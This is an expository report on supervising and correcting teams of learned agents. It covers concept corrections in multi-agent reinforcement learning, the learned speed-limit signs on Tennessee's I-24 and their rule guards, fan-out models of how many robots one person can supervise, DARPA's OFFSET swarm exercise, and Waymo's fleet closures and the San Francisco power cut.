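Wrong information can bypass corrections to a concept policy. On real robots, the soft policy won 2 of 20 games on its own and none with its concepts corrected. Its unnamed channel was still passing on what it had learned in simulation, and no one could correct the values in that channel without knowing what they stood for. Hard policies don't have this channel, so their designers must list everything the policy needs. When the designers trained hard policies in simulation without direction and distance, the win rate in two-against-two games fell from 83 to 23 percent.

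Overwriting a concept also has no effect if the decision doesn't depend on it. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four positions in a loop, where positions 1 and 3 earn a point and 2 and 4 earn nothing. The concept "even number" separates the good positions from the bad ones. The concept "multiple of three" groups positions 1, 2 and 4 together, so a policy that has only this concept can't act well in all of them, however accurately the concept is predicted, and correcting it would be a waste of effort.

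They define the error ε of a set of concepts as the largest difference in how much an action is worth between any two situations that share the same concept values. The loss in total reward compared with the best policy is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With the discount γ at 0.9, this comes to 200ε, so the guarantee is loose, but an algorithm can still minimise ε to pick a few concepts from a long list. Their experiments cover single agents. In a team, a concept may matter only because a teammate reacts to it, and the measure would have to include that.

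In some recent work on teams, correcting a concept can't change what the agents do. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert raising the probability of a concept from 0.1 to 1 in a StarCraft team. But their concepts are in the mixing network, which combines the agents' estimates into a team value during training. Each agent acts on its own estimate, so the edit would change the team value but no agent's action. The paper reports strong win rates but no battles with corrected concepts. HARP's groups appear to have the same weakness.

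Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, put the concepts inside each agent, where an edit could affect the agent's choice. Their system, ELV, won more than 90 percent of battles on one of the hardest StarCraft maps. However, ELV discovers its own concepts, and people have to work out afterwards what each one means. In one battle, "Concept 9" became active when the agents turned to counter-attack, and the researchers linked it to a particular enemy unit in that run. A manager can't correct Concept 9 without knowing what it should be, and its meaning may change the next time the team trains.

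Even when the concepts are well named, someone has to find the wrong value in time. In five-against-five tag, the hard policy predicts 28 concept values for each defender, or 140 for the team at every step, and a program checked them all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of concept models outside reinforcement learning, limits how many corrections a person can make and directs them to the concepts most likely to change the result. HARP's trigger similarly selects moments in a battle. A usable system would need to do both, showing the person the few values that matter at the few moments when a correction could still help.

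## Speed limit signs run by 67 learned agents on a Tennessee highway

The teams described so far worked in simulators, apart from a few robot demonstrations. Since 8 March 2024, a team of learned agents has set the legal speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee, a highway that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Frames called gantries span the road about every half mile, 34 toward Nashville and 33 away from it. Each displays a speed limit that can change every 30 seconds, so that drivers slow down before they reach a traffic jam.

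The Tennessee Department of Transportation runs the signs, and a group at Vanderbilt University trained the policy. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first weeks of operation. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports six months of data.

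### What each sign observes and chooses

Each sign is one agent. Below, "downstream" means further along the way that drivers are going, and "upstream" means where they are coming from. A sign observes five numbers:

- the average traffic speed at its own radar sensor, which usually stands just downstream of the sign
- the occupancy there, a measure of how densely vehicles fill the road
- the speed and the occupancy at the next sign upstream
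- the speed limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen

Each agent sets its sign to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each receives its downstream neighbour's choice before making its own. No agent observes the whole road, but information about a jam can pass upstream from sign to sign within one round of decisions.

The reward for sign i at time t has three parts:

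rᵢ = wₐ × adaptability + wₛ × safety + wₘ × mobility

The adaptability part penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety part favours limits that step down smoothly as drivers approach a jam, and the mobility part favours high limits when traffic allows them. The weights wₐ, wₛ and wₘ set how much each part counts. A sign would do badly on mobility if it always showed 30 mph and on adaptability if it always showed 70 mph.

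### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

The researchers trained eight signs on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the same highway. Each practice run simulated two hours. In the first, cars from an entrance ramp joined heavy traffic and a queue formed. In the second, the researchers halved the highway traffic and the queue cleared. They assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs, although one obedient car can slow the cars behind it.

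All eight signs learned one shared policy, which the researchers copied into every real sign. Copying a policy into a larger team in the collection game required a new way of representing teammates, but here each sign takes the same five inputs regardless of how many other signs there are. The researchers first tried the policy on 34 simulated signs over the full 17 miles. In January 2024 it began running on live highway data without controlling anything, and in March the state connected it to the signs.

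### Rules imposed after training

A reward can encourage a policy to follow a rule but can't guarantee it. Road authorities need that guarantee, so the researchers wrapped the trained policy in ordinary code that enforces four rules.

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal standard for road signs, allows the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next in a slowdown. Drivers may see 70, 60 and 50 in turn, but not 70, 50 and 30. The researchers enforce this with action masking, a filter on the network's choices like the one in the Dematic warehouse. If the next sign downstream shows 40, this one may show 30, 40 or 50. Suppose the network gives 60 mph a probability of 60 percent, 50 mph 25 percent, 40 mph 10 percent and 30 mph 5 percent. The mask removes 60 mph and scales up the other probabilities, so the sign shows 50 with a probability of 62.5 percent,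 40 with 25 percent and 30 with 12.5 percent. The mask does not restrict increases, so drivers leaving a jam may go straight from a 30 sign to a 70 sign.

The mask also does some of the coordination. If one sign shows 30, the three signs before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60, even if their networks all choose 70. Drivers see the first lowered limit about a mile and a half before the 30. Zhang and colleagues credit both the safety reward and the mask for the smooth slowdowns. They don't report how often the mask changed a sign's choice, so it is unclear how much of the coordination the signs learned.

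The second rule came from the state's traffic management center, where operators watch the road. It requires posted limits to stay close to the actual speed of traffic, so that the authorities can easily explain them to drivers. The code checks only the two extreme choices, where large gaps are most likely:

- If the network chooses 30 but traffic is moving at 47 mph, the sign shows 50, the next multiple of ten above the traffic speed. It shows less if the 10 mph rule requires it.
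- If the network chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 33 mph, the sign shows 40.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rule excludes more unusual ways of breaking up waves of stop-and-go traffic.

Third, every sign has a maximum speed, and the code lowers any higher choice to that maximum. The maximum is 70 mph on most of the road, but 65 or 55 on some stretches because of their geometry and for safety. The operators can also set a temporary maximum, for example during roadworks.

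The last rule is a local design requirement that forbids a "bounce", a single sign with a higher limit than the signs on either side of it. The rule is presumably there to stop drivers speeding up for half a mile and then braking again. If drivers would pass signs showing 30, 60 and then 50, the code lowers the 60 to 50, while the formula in the 2024 paper would lower it to 30. Both remove the bounce, but anyone who rebuilds the system should check the researchers' published code.

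### How often the policy's choice stands

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024 the signs made 34 million decisions, which the paper rounds to 35 million. The table shows the percentage of the policy's choices that reached the signs unchanged and the percentage that each guard changed. A choice counts as the policy's own even if the mask had limited the options.

| Signs and time of day | Policy's choice stood | Changed to match traffic | Lowered to the maximum | Changed to remove a bounce |
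|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs, into Nashville, all day | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| All signs, out of Nashville, all day | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, into Nashville, all day | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, out of Nashville, all day | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, into Nashville, rush hour | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, out of Nashville, rush hour | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

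The paper's headline figure, that the policy is in control up to 98 percent of the time, covers only signs with a 70 mph maximum and averages over the whole day. On an empty road at night, 70 is the right limit and the guards have nothing to correct. They make most of their corrections when the signs matter most, and in the afternoon rush out of Nashville they changed more than one decision in eight.

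The code often has to lower speeds to the legal maximum, which is a harmless result of using one policy for every sign. The policy was trained on a road where 70 mph was always legal, so in light traffic it chooses 70 at a sign with a maximum of 55, and every 30 seconds the code lowers that choice to 55.

### What operators can change

Nobody approves the individual limits. Each of the 67 agents makes two decisions a minute, for a total of 134, far more than a person could check. The state's traffic software sends sensor data to the policy, receives the limits, checks them against the rules and posts them. Operators record crashes and closed lanes in the same software. These records determine what the separate lane signs show, such as a red X over a closed lane, but they are not among the policy's five inputs.

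The operators control speed directly by setting the maximum. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and takes effect immediately, without changing the agents. If residents near the highway complained about noise at night, a maximum of 50 mph after 10 p.m. would make the road quieter, much as the filter would close the warehouse's two noisy stations.

The published order of the steps can cause a sudden drop in the speed limit between signs. The code applies the maximum speeds after all the signs have chosen, so each sign reacts to its neighbour's choice before the maximum lowers it. Suppose an operator sets one sign to 40 for roadworks in light traffic. Its network still chooses 70, so the next sign upstream also shows 70, and drivers face a drop of 30 mph. The state's software should catch this when it checks the limits, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe what happens when a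 check fails. The operator can avoid the drop by also setting maximums of 60 and 50 on the two signs before the roadworks.

A maximum can only lower the speed limit on a sign, and Zhang and colleagues describe no way for an operator to raise it above the policy's choice. If a faulty sensor reported slow traffic on an empty road, an operator who saw the mistake on camera would have to get the sensor data corrected to raise the limit.

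Engineers can change more than operators can. The 10 mph step, the threshold for dense traffic and the bounce rule are ordinary code, so changing them requires a new software release but no retraining. Each release runs for about a month on live data at Vanderbilt, and then the state tests it against a checklist. The team had completed 16 releases by December 2024.

Other changes, including adding a new input, would need retraining. The reward weights affected the policy only during training, so the state can't adjust them now to make smooth slowdowns count for more than high speeds. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), the state's own evaluation, lists weather data among the desired improvements. A hand-written rule that lowers the maximum speeds in heavy rain would be quicker, though the agents would not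 have learned to plan around it.

### The gap between the simulator and the road

The developers trained the policy on simulated traffic partly because construction of the signs and sensors ran late. Castro and Barbour explain that the developers had no road data until June 2023, and they recommend that future projects wait for reliable sensors before developing a model. The developers would have needed a simulator even with real data, because no state would let untrained agents set speed limits for commuters.

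Castro and Barbour also write that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios". Both papers by Zhang and colleagues instead describe a policy that the researchers trained in simulation and then deployed. The state's phrase may refer to the engineers' updates. The difference matters to a manager because a policy that kept learning could change its behaviour without anyone deciding it should.

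In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the simulator differed from the road. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between each pair of sets, which is roughly the average amount the observations in one set would have to shift to match the other. The distances were small between simulated runs, larger between real days, and largest between simulated runs and real days. The sensors also reported at different intervals, every minute in training and every 30 seconds on the road.

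The guards seldom intervene, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the policy copes well with the mismatch. Infrequent intervention is weak evidence, because a policy can satisfy all four rules the guards check and still warn drivers too late. Tests of the warnings themselves are more convincing.

### Better warnings

For those tests the researchers used I-24 MOTION, 276 cameras that track individual vehicles on 4.2 miles of the road. They calculated what drivers would have encountered there between 6 and 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024. If a driver slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the earlier sign should have shown 30. The learned policy got this right 88.6 percent of the time. The rule-based program that had previously run the signs got it right 74.4 percent of the time when it ran in the background on the same sensor data. The paper's summary reports this gap as a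 14 percent improvement, but it is 14 percentage points. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 percent.

This is the fairest comparison in the study because both programs ran on the same mornings, although it covers only seven signs in one direction. When the researchers scored the learned policy with the radar data that the signs use, they overstated its success rate by almost ten points, at 98.0 percent.

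Using camera data instead of radar data raised the policy's success rate from 88.6 to 94.0 percent. Setting a separate limit for each lane would have raised it to 96.1 percent, but the state requires the same limit in every lane. A manager could make either improvement without retraining, by buying better sensors or changing a rule.

The signs also reacted faster to unexpected jams, such as those after a crash. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 such jams by hand on charts of the radar data from January to June 2024. On average, the policy lowered a limit less than a minute after a jam started, 75 percent less than the 2.15 minutes the rule-based program took. The control center's own records began more than nine minutes after the start of a jam. Some operators now treat a lowered limit at an odd time or place as a sign of a crash and check the nearby cameras.

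Castro and Barbour asked four staff members about periods before 8 March 2024, when rules still controlled the signs. The operators seem to like the system, and one rated its suggestions five out of five, but their praise isn't evidence for the learned policy.

### Whether crashes fell

Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with crashes in the year after. They counted a sign as active when it showed a speed below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old sensor data through the software to work out when the signs would have been active. Crashes near active signs fell 14 percent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, while crashes near inactive signs rose 12 percent, from 23.6 to 26.5.

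The abstract reports that the system "has reduced the crash rate by 26%", which appears to be the sum of those two changes. The total number of crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 a month before to 42.3 after. The reasoning behind the sum is that crashes near active signs would also have risen by 12 percent without the signs. On that assumption, the reduction is about 23 percent, since 15.8 is 23 percent less than 18.4 × 1.12. The assumption is plausible because traffic grew by 6.6 percent, but it is still an assumption. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the project, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), uses the 14 percent figure.

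Even the 14 percent drop, from about 221 crashes in one year to 190 in the next, could be luck. If crashes happen independently, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Older sensors may also have made it harder to tell active from inactive in the earlier year. Gu and Han (2025) found the old radar data too limited for their own comparison in the University of Tennessee study *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, so they bought data from elsewhere.

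Most importantly, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the learned policy, because the policy controlled the signs for only 104 days of the "after" year and rules controlled them for the rest. The figures are evidence about electronic speed limits in general, which other roads have had for decades.

Castro and Barbour came closer to isolating the effect of the learned policy. They split the period after June 2023 into three phases and compared each with the average for the same months in earlier years.

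| Phase | Crashes, earlier years | Crashes, this phase | Rear-end crashes, change | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, June–September 2023 | 448 | 369 (−18%) | −17% | 6 → 4 |
| State's new software with fixed rules, September 2023–February 2024 | 827 | 822 (−1%) | 0% | 14 → 17 |
| Learned policy, March–December 2024 | 1,528 | 1,283 (−16%) | −23% | 27 → 30 |

Rear-end crashes fell from 662 to 510 under the learned policy, which is encouraging because a warning of slow traffic should prevent that kind of crash. But total crashes had fallen just as much in the first summer, when no learned policy controlled the signs. The phase with fixed rules also included the whole winter, and by 2024 drivers had had more time to get used to the signs. Alternating the learned policy and the fixed rules week by week would have separated the policy's effect from the effects of season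 and familiarity. The state didn't want to switch the system off to collect data, but alternating would have kept the warnings on every week.

In the first year of the signs, crashes on two other highways near Nashville were 13 percent above their earlier average, while crashes on I-24 were 2 percent below its earlier average. That is good evidence that something on I-24 helped, but the signs may not have been the only cause, because the state had also installed lane signs, emergency pull-offs and better detection of stopped cars there.

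### What the signs cost drivers and the state

The policy does not take journey time as an input, and its mobility reward only favours high limits. Gu and Han found that rush-hour congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier after the signs arrived and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute to the system's cautious settings. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), which summarises their study, gives an average journey into Nashville of 26 minutes before the signs and 32.5 minutes afterwards. Castro and Barbour found a much smaller increase under the learned policy, from 21.9 to 23.5 minutes. Growing traffic probably explains part of both increases.

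Some of the lost time may come from the rules around the policy. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez et al., 2026) uses a traffic model to calculate that ideal speed limits could have removed 65 percent of the delay on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of I-24 one November morning. Tightening the maximum difference in speed limit between neighbouring 400-metre segments from 10 to 1.5 km/h lowered the share of delay that could be removed by 27 percentage points, while a minimum limit of 50 km/h lowered it by less than one. The federal 10 mph rule works out at about 8 km/h per segment, near the loose end of that range, so its effect is probably modest. The model assumes that every driver obeys, so the real signs could never remove that much delay.

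The manager has the least control over whether drivers obey the signs. Gu and Han warn that the benefits will shrink if commuters learn they can ignore the signs, and they recommend police or automatic enforcement during congestion.

Estimates of the project's return vary widely. It cost about $74.5 million, of which only $5.8 million was for the AI system. Castro and Barbour estimate benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. Some of the gap comes from accounting, since Castro and Barbour count 15 years of benefits and discount later years much less. They also value the prevented crashes at $29.8 million a year, while Gu and Han value them at $10.1 million. Of the higher figure, $13.2 million comes from one fewer fatal crash a year, a difference that could easily be chance.

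### The system in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Castro and Barbour listed the AI system as being in full-time use at the control center, and the state was looking for other highways that could use it. The federal summaries from the summer of 2026 present it as a working example for other states, but their data end earlier, so they don't show whether the same policy still controls the signs.

The federal government gave environmental approval on 16 June 2026 to new toll lanes on I-24, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 Southeast Choice Lanes*. If the toll lanes keep moving while the ordinary lanes are stuck, the average speed across all lanes would not describe either group, and a single limit would not suit both. Engineers could partly address this without retraining by giving the policy data from the ordinary lanes only. A sign for the toll lanes would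 need separate testing, because the policy was never trained on a road where traffic flows freely in one lane and is stopped in the next.

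## How many robots one person can supervise

The operators in Tennessee can run 67 agents because they don't approve individual speed limits. Most robot teams need a person more often, because robots get stuck, finish their work or head somewhere the manager no longer wants them. How often this happens and how long each intervention takes limit how many robots one person can supervise and determine how much a simpler control would help.

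### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. The usual formula comes from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to put it right. The fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is NT/IT + 1. If a robot can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11, because the person can attend to ten other robots while the first works alone. The manager partly chooses the fan-out, since accepting worse performance lengthens the neglect time.

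In a mixed team, each robot must be able to work alone while the person attends to all the others. If one of the eleven robots can work alone for only 120 seconds, the person has time for only four others, so the team shrinks to five. A supervisor who visited that robot more often than the rest could manage a few more.

Crandall and colleagues intend the formula for independent robots, which can't do each other's jobs and don't affect each other's performance. By definition, the robots in a trained team are not independent. In the Dematic warehouse, one fault can stall several robots, because a picking robot that stops also holds up the vehicles waiting for it. Teamwork can also reduce the attention a supervisor needs to give, as when the simulated escort robots closed the gap left by a lost member without help.

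### Robots that need help at the same time

The formula assumes that the robots need help one after another. On that assumption, a person supervising eleven robots would be busy every second but never fall behind. If the faults come at random instead, with the same average times, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 64 seconds before each 30 seconds of help. With five robots, the average wait is about 14 seconds.

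Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time WT to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 30 seconds reduces the number of robots in the example from 11 to 6. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Keeping the supervisor's busy time to 70 percent would alone reduce the number from 11 to 7.

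In a test of the idea, 12 people, most of them with military and flying experience, each supervised four simulated attack drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because the person hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. Including the measured waits in the calculation lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

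These results suggest that a simple control can't increase fan-out much by itself. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into finding the robot that needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part of that time. If a one-click command saved 5 of the 30 seconds, fan-out in the example would rise only from 11 robots to 13. A display that shows which robot is in trouble could save more time, and so could agents that ask for help at the right moment.

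### How long people dare to look away

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they stopped making progress. The results were too high, because real users didn't wait that long. They redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and assigned short trips when they didn't trust a robot with a long one.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. Suppose a robot can work alone for 300 seconds but its supervisor checks it after 90. The original formula gives 11 robots if neglect time is 300 seconds, but only 4 if it is 90. An overconfident supervisor who returns after 600 seconds finds that the robot has worked poorly for half that time.

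The second mistake seems more likely when a trained team's surroundings have changed. A manager who has watched the team work well for months has no reason to check on it sooner on the day the new shelving arrives.

### Commanding groups

One way to supervise more robots is to give orders to groups. If one order takes 30 seconds and keeps ten robots busy for 300 seconds, the same arithmetic gives 11 groups, or 110 robots. But this only saves time on giving orders. If each of 100 robots also needs 30 seconds of individual help once an hour, the supervisor would spend 50 minutes of every hour on that help.

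In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) extended the new model to groups over three experiments. Perkins found that group commands are necessary at large scale but make it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual agents. For example, a warehouse manager who sends "the left-hand team" to a new zone may not see that one of its vehicles never left.

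### One commander in a mock town

OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested group commands outdoors. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, which took place in November 2021 at an army training town in Fort Campbell. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the town for printed markers that stood for clues, enemies and explosives. Some markers could disable a robot by radio.

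The commander couldn't see the town and worked in a virtual-reality headset that showed it as a three-dimensional model, with a symbol for each robot. Using hand controllers, the commander pointed at a building or robot and chose a "tactic" from a menu, such as inspecting a building, surrounding an area, going to a place, stopping, or returning to the launch area. The commander could choose individual robots or a labelled group, or let a program called the dispatcher pick nearby robots with the right equipment. The commander could also launch parts of a plan written before the mission. On one day, a plan of eight tactics was enough to start sending out 91 real robots.

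Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned these signals into a score, and 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached that level. This is 3.1 percent, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (The paper's figure of 3.2 percent seems to come from dividing by the normal estimates alone.)

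The overload rate varied over time. On 16 November the commander kept as many robots as possible moving for an audience of official visitors. Commanders usually waited for robots that were blocking each other to get free on their own, but this time the commander issued extra tactics to clear them. In the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload, and after that the share fell below 5 percent. Swarm size can't explain the longest overload, which came the next day and lasted just over four minutes. The radio network had failed, and the commander was struggling to issue orders after the team switched to 30 simulated robots.

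The commanders mostly kept working when they were overloaded. They issued new tactics, counted disabled robots and tried to find out why others hadn't moved. One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher couldn't be trusted to tell real robots from simulated ones. The commander then had to pick out simulated drones one by one, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

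Software could take over some of the work when a supervisor is overloaded. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system that adapts to the supervisor's measured workload. In its overload condition, every workload estimate except the physical one was lower with the system. But people can lose track of work they have handed over, and losing track was the main source of delay for Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators.

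### How far the result reaches

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of robots, which is probably true for an expert with a support crew. But the study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger, passed on messages and walked among the grounded drones to revive them.

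The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. During the visitors' shift, the commander deployed 103 different robots from a fleet of 91 real and 30 simulated robots. The shift with the most real robots, 140 in the launch area, had two commanders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, intended for one operator and more than 150 vehicles.

The workload scores could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so the study used a constant for visual workload, the average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. A constant can't show when the commander had too much to watch, which is a serious gap because the job is mostly watching. Stress raised heart rate and breathing, which made physical workload look too high. The study also didn't measure whether the mission suffered when the commanders' workload was high.

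*FleetScape* (2026) tests more directly what a supervisor knows. Participants supervised 5, 10 or 15 drones in a similar model landscape. The researchers paused the mission, hid the display and asked participants about the situation. Such a test could reveal problems that supervisors fail to notice, like those Cummings and Mitchell found, which a heart-rate monitor would miss.

### Scripted tactics and learned policies

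The commander of the OFFSET robots chose scripted tactics from a library, some of them contributed by outside groups, and each robot planned its route with a search algorithm. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), related work that the programme tested in the field, a user marks regions on a touch-sensitive tablet. Each robot then calculates its movements so that the time the swarm spends in each area roughly matches the markings. The markings work much like the maps in the collection game, but the robots use calculation instead of training.

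Scripted tactics make supervision easier in ways that a learned team may not. "Inspect this building" means the same thing every time, and a voice in the supervisor's headset announces when the tactic fails. A learned policy may fail without any signal, as when the cooking agents ordered to "fly" did something else. Their supervisor would have to check after each order, which would add to interaction time and shorten the time the supervisor is willing to look away.

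A learned team might still need less attention overall. Much of the OFFSET commanders' work came from robots blocking one another at launch, and agents can train together to avoid collisions. A fair test would have the same supervisors manage a scripted team and a learned team through the same interface.

### When the number of robots changes

Managers can also add and remove robots, which affects the supervisor. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking under a simple scripted rule. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

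People tended to report the same or higher workload after the flock shrank by two drones between clips, and the same or lower workload after it grew by two, compared with when its size stayed the same. Withdrawing a few robots may therefore give a tired supervisor little relief at first. When the flock's size changed by eight drones, the workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease.

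Hunt and colleagues conclude that large changes "shock" people and reset their workload, and suggest using large reductions to give operators relief. The evidence for this is weak and comes mainly from participants' comments about feeling surprised or panicked. The researchers had originally predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings showed the opposite. The task is also narrow because, as they point out, software could often report a missing drone automatically.

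### Interventions that make things worse

Interacting with a robot can lower its performance, as Crandall and colleagues note. Swarms are especially sensitive to this, because a new order that arrives before the robots have adjusted to the last one can split the group. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the supervisor's display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. This was meant to help, but people became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the harder sessions. A manager with ten adjustable style settings could likewise become fixated on adjusting them and lose track of a team that is already doing well.

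There is less evidence of harm in teams of trained agents. The closest example is the tag games with real robots, where some extra corrections may have led the defenders to win fewer games. However, a program made those corrections rather than a person.

Human intervention can also be worth the added workload. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes underground exploration robots designed to need very little human involvement. At their first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. The team later let the supervisor steer robots with a joystick and send them to chosen points, although the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew.

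## Robotaxi fleets and the power to clear an area

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on a scale far larger than that of the supervision experiments. It has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Every car runs software called the Waymo Driver, much of which learned its behaviour from data.

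Robotaxis already face both environmental and social change. Streets flood, traffic lights fail and road crews close lanes. The people around the cars also change what they will accept, for example when police want a street cleared or a crowd becomes hostile to the cars.

### A team mainly when something goes wrong

Robotaxis are a team only in a limited sense. Each can carry a passenger without the others, unlike a vehicle in the Dematic warehouse, which can't load without a picking robot. But robotaxis share the roads, so one can block another, and they share a pool of remote staff, so each request for help can lengthen the wait for the rest.

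The two kinds of dependence don't matter much on an ordinary day, but both mattered in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A post from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars before others. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

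### Closing, pausing and answering

The company can close part of the map. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, already requires companies to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the approved places and conditions (*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). Closing a district presumably works in much the same way, by shrinking the area where the cars may go. A closure is stricter than the maps in the collection game, which an agent could ignore with little penalty.

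The company can also pause service, either in one area or everywhere. The cars then stop taking passengers, park and return to their depots.

Remote staff handle smaller problems. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote drivers, who steer, brake and accelerate the car from a distance, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal while its own software drives. If a car stops at a junction because its software cannot determine whether it may go, an assistant can confirm that it may, and the software still decides how to cross. The assistant's answer is an input to the driving policy and does not change the policy itself.

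The DMV first proposed individual permits for both jobs, then decided not to require them for assistants. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that assistants don't drive, and that permits would burden the companies because these workers change jobs often. Assistants still need a driver's licence, training and a certificate from the company for each type of request they answer.

### Los Angeles, June 2025

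On Sunday 8 June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids, people set fire to at least five Waymo cars in Los Angeles. Waymo then removed its cars from downtown with guidance from the city's police (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests*, 2025). The next day it stopped serving downtown but kept operating in the rest of the Los Angeles region (Fortune, 2025). It also suspended service in part of San Francisco (SiliconANGLE, *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations*, 2025).

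This was mostly a social change. Waymo told CBS News (2025) that it didn't think protesters had targeted its cars, which "happened to be present". 404 Media (2025) describes a possible source of hostility, which is that the cars constantly film their surroundings. That April it had reported that Los Angeles police had obtained a Waymo's footage while investigating a hit-and-run. (Waymo says it requires a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order.) Whatever the motive, software that is good at avoiding pedestrians has no obvious way to work out that the car itself has become a target, while a person following the news can.

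The closure suited the problem well because nobody had to understand or change the driving software, and passengers outside downtown kept their service. But it came only after the fires, because people had to notice the danger and decide to act. Waymo didn't publish how long the order took to reach the cars or how long the last car took to leave.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some with passengers inside (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

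A safety precaution was part of the cause. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that the car sometimes also asks remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. The company introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

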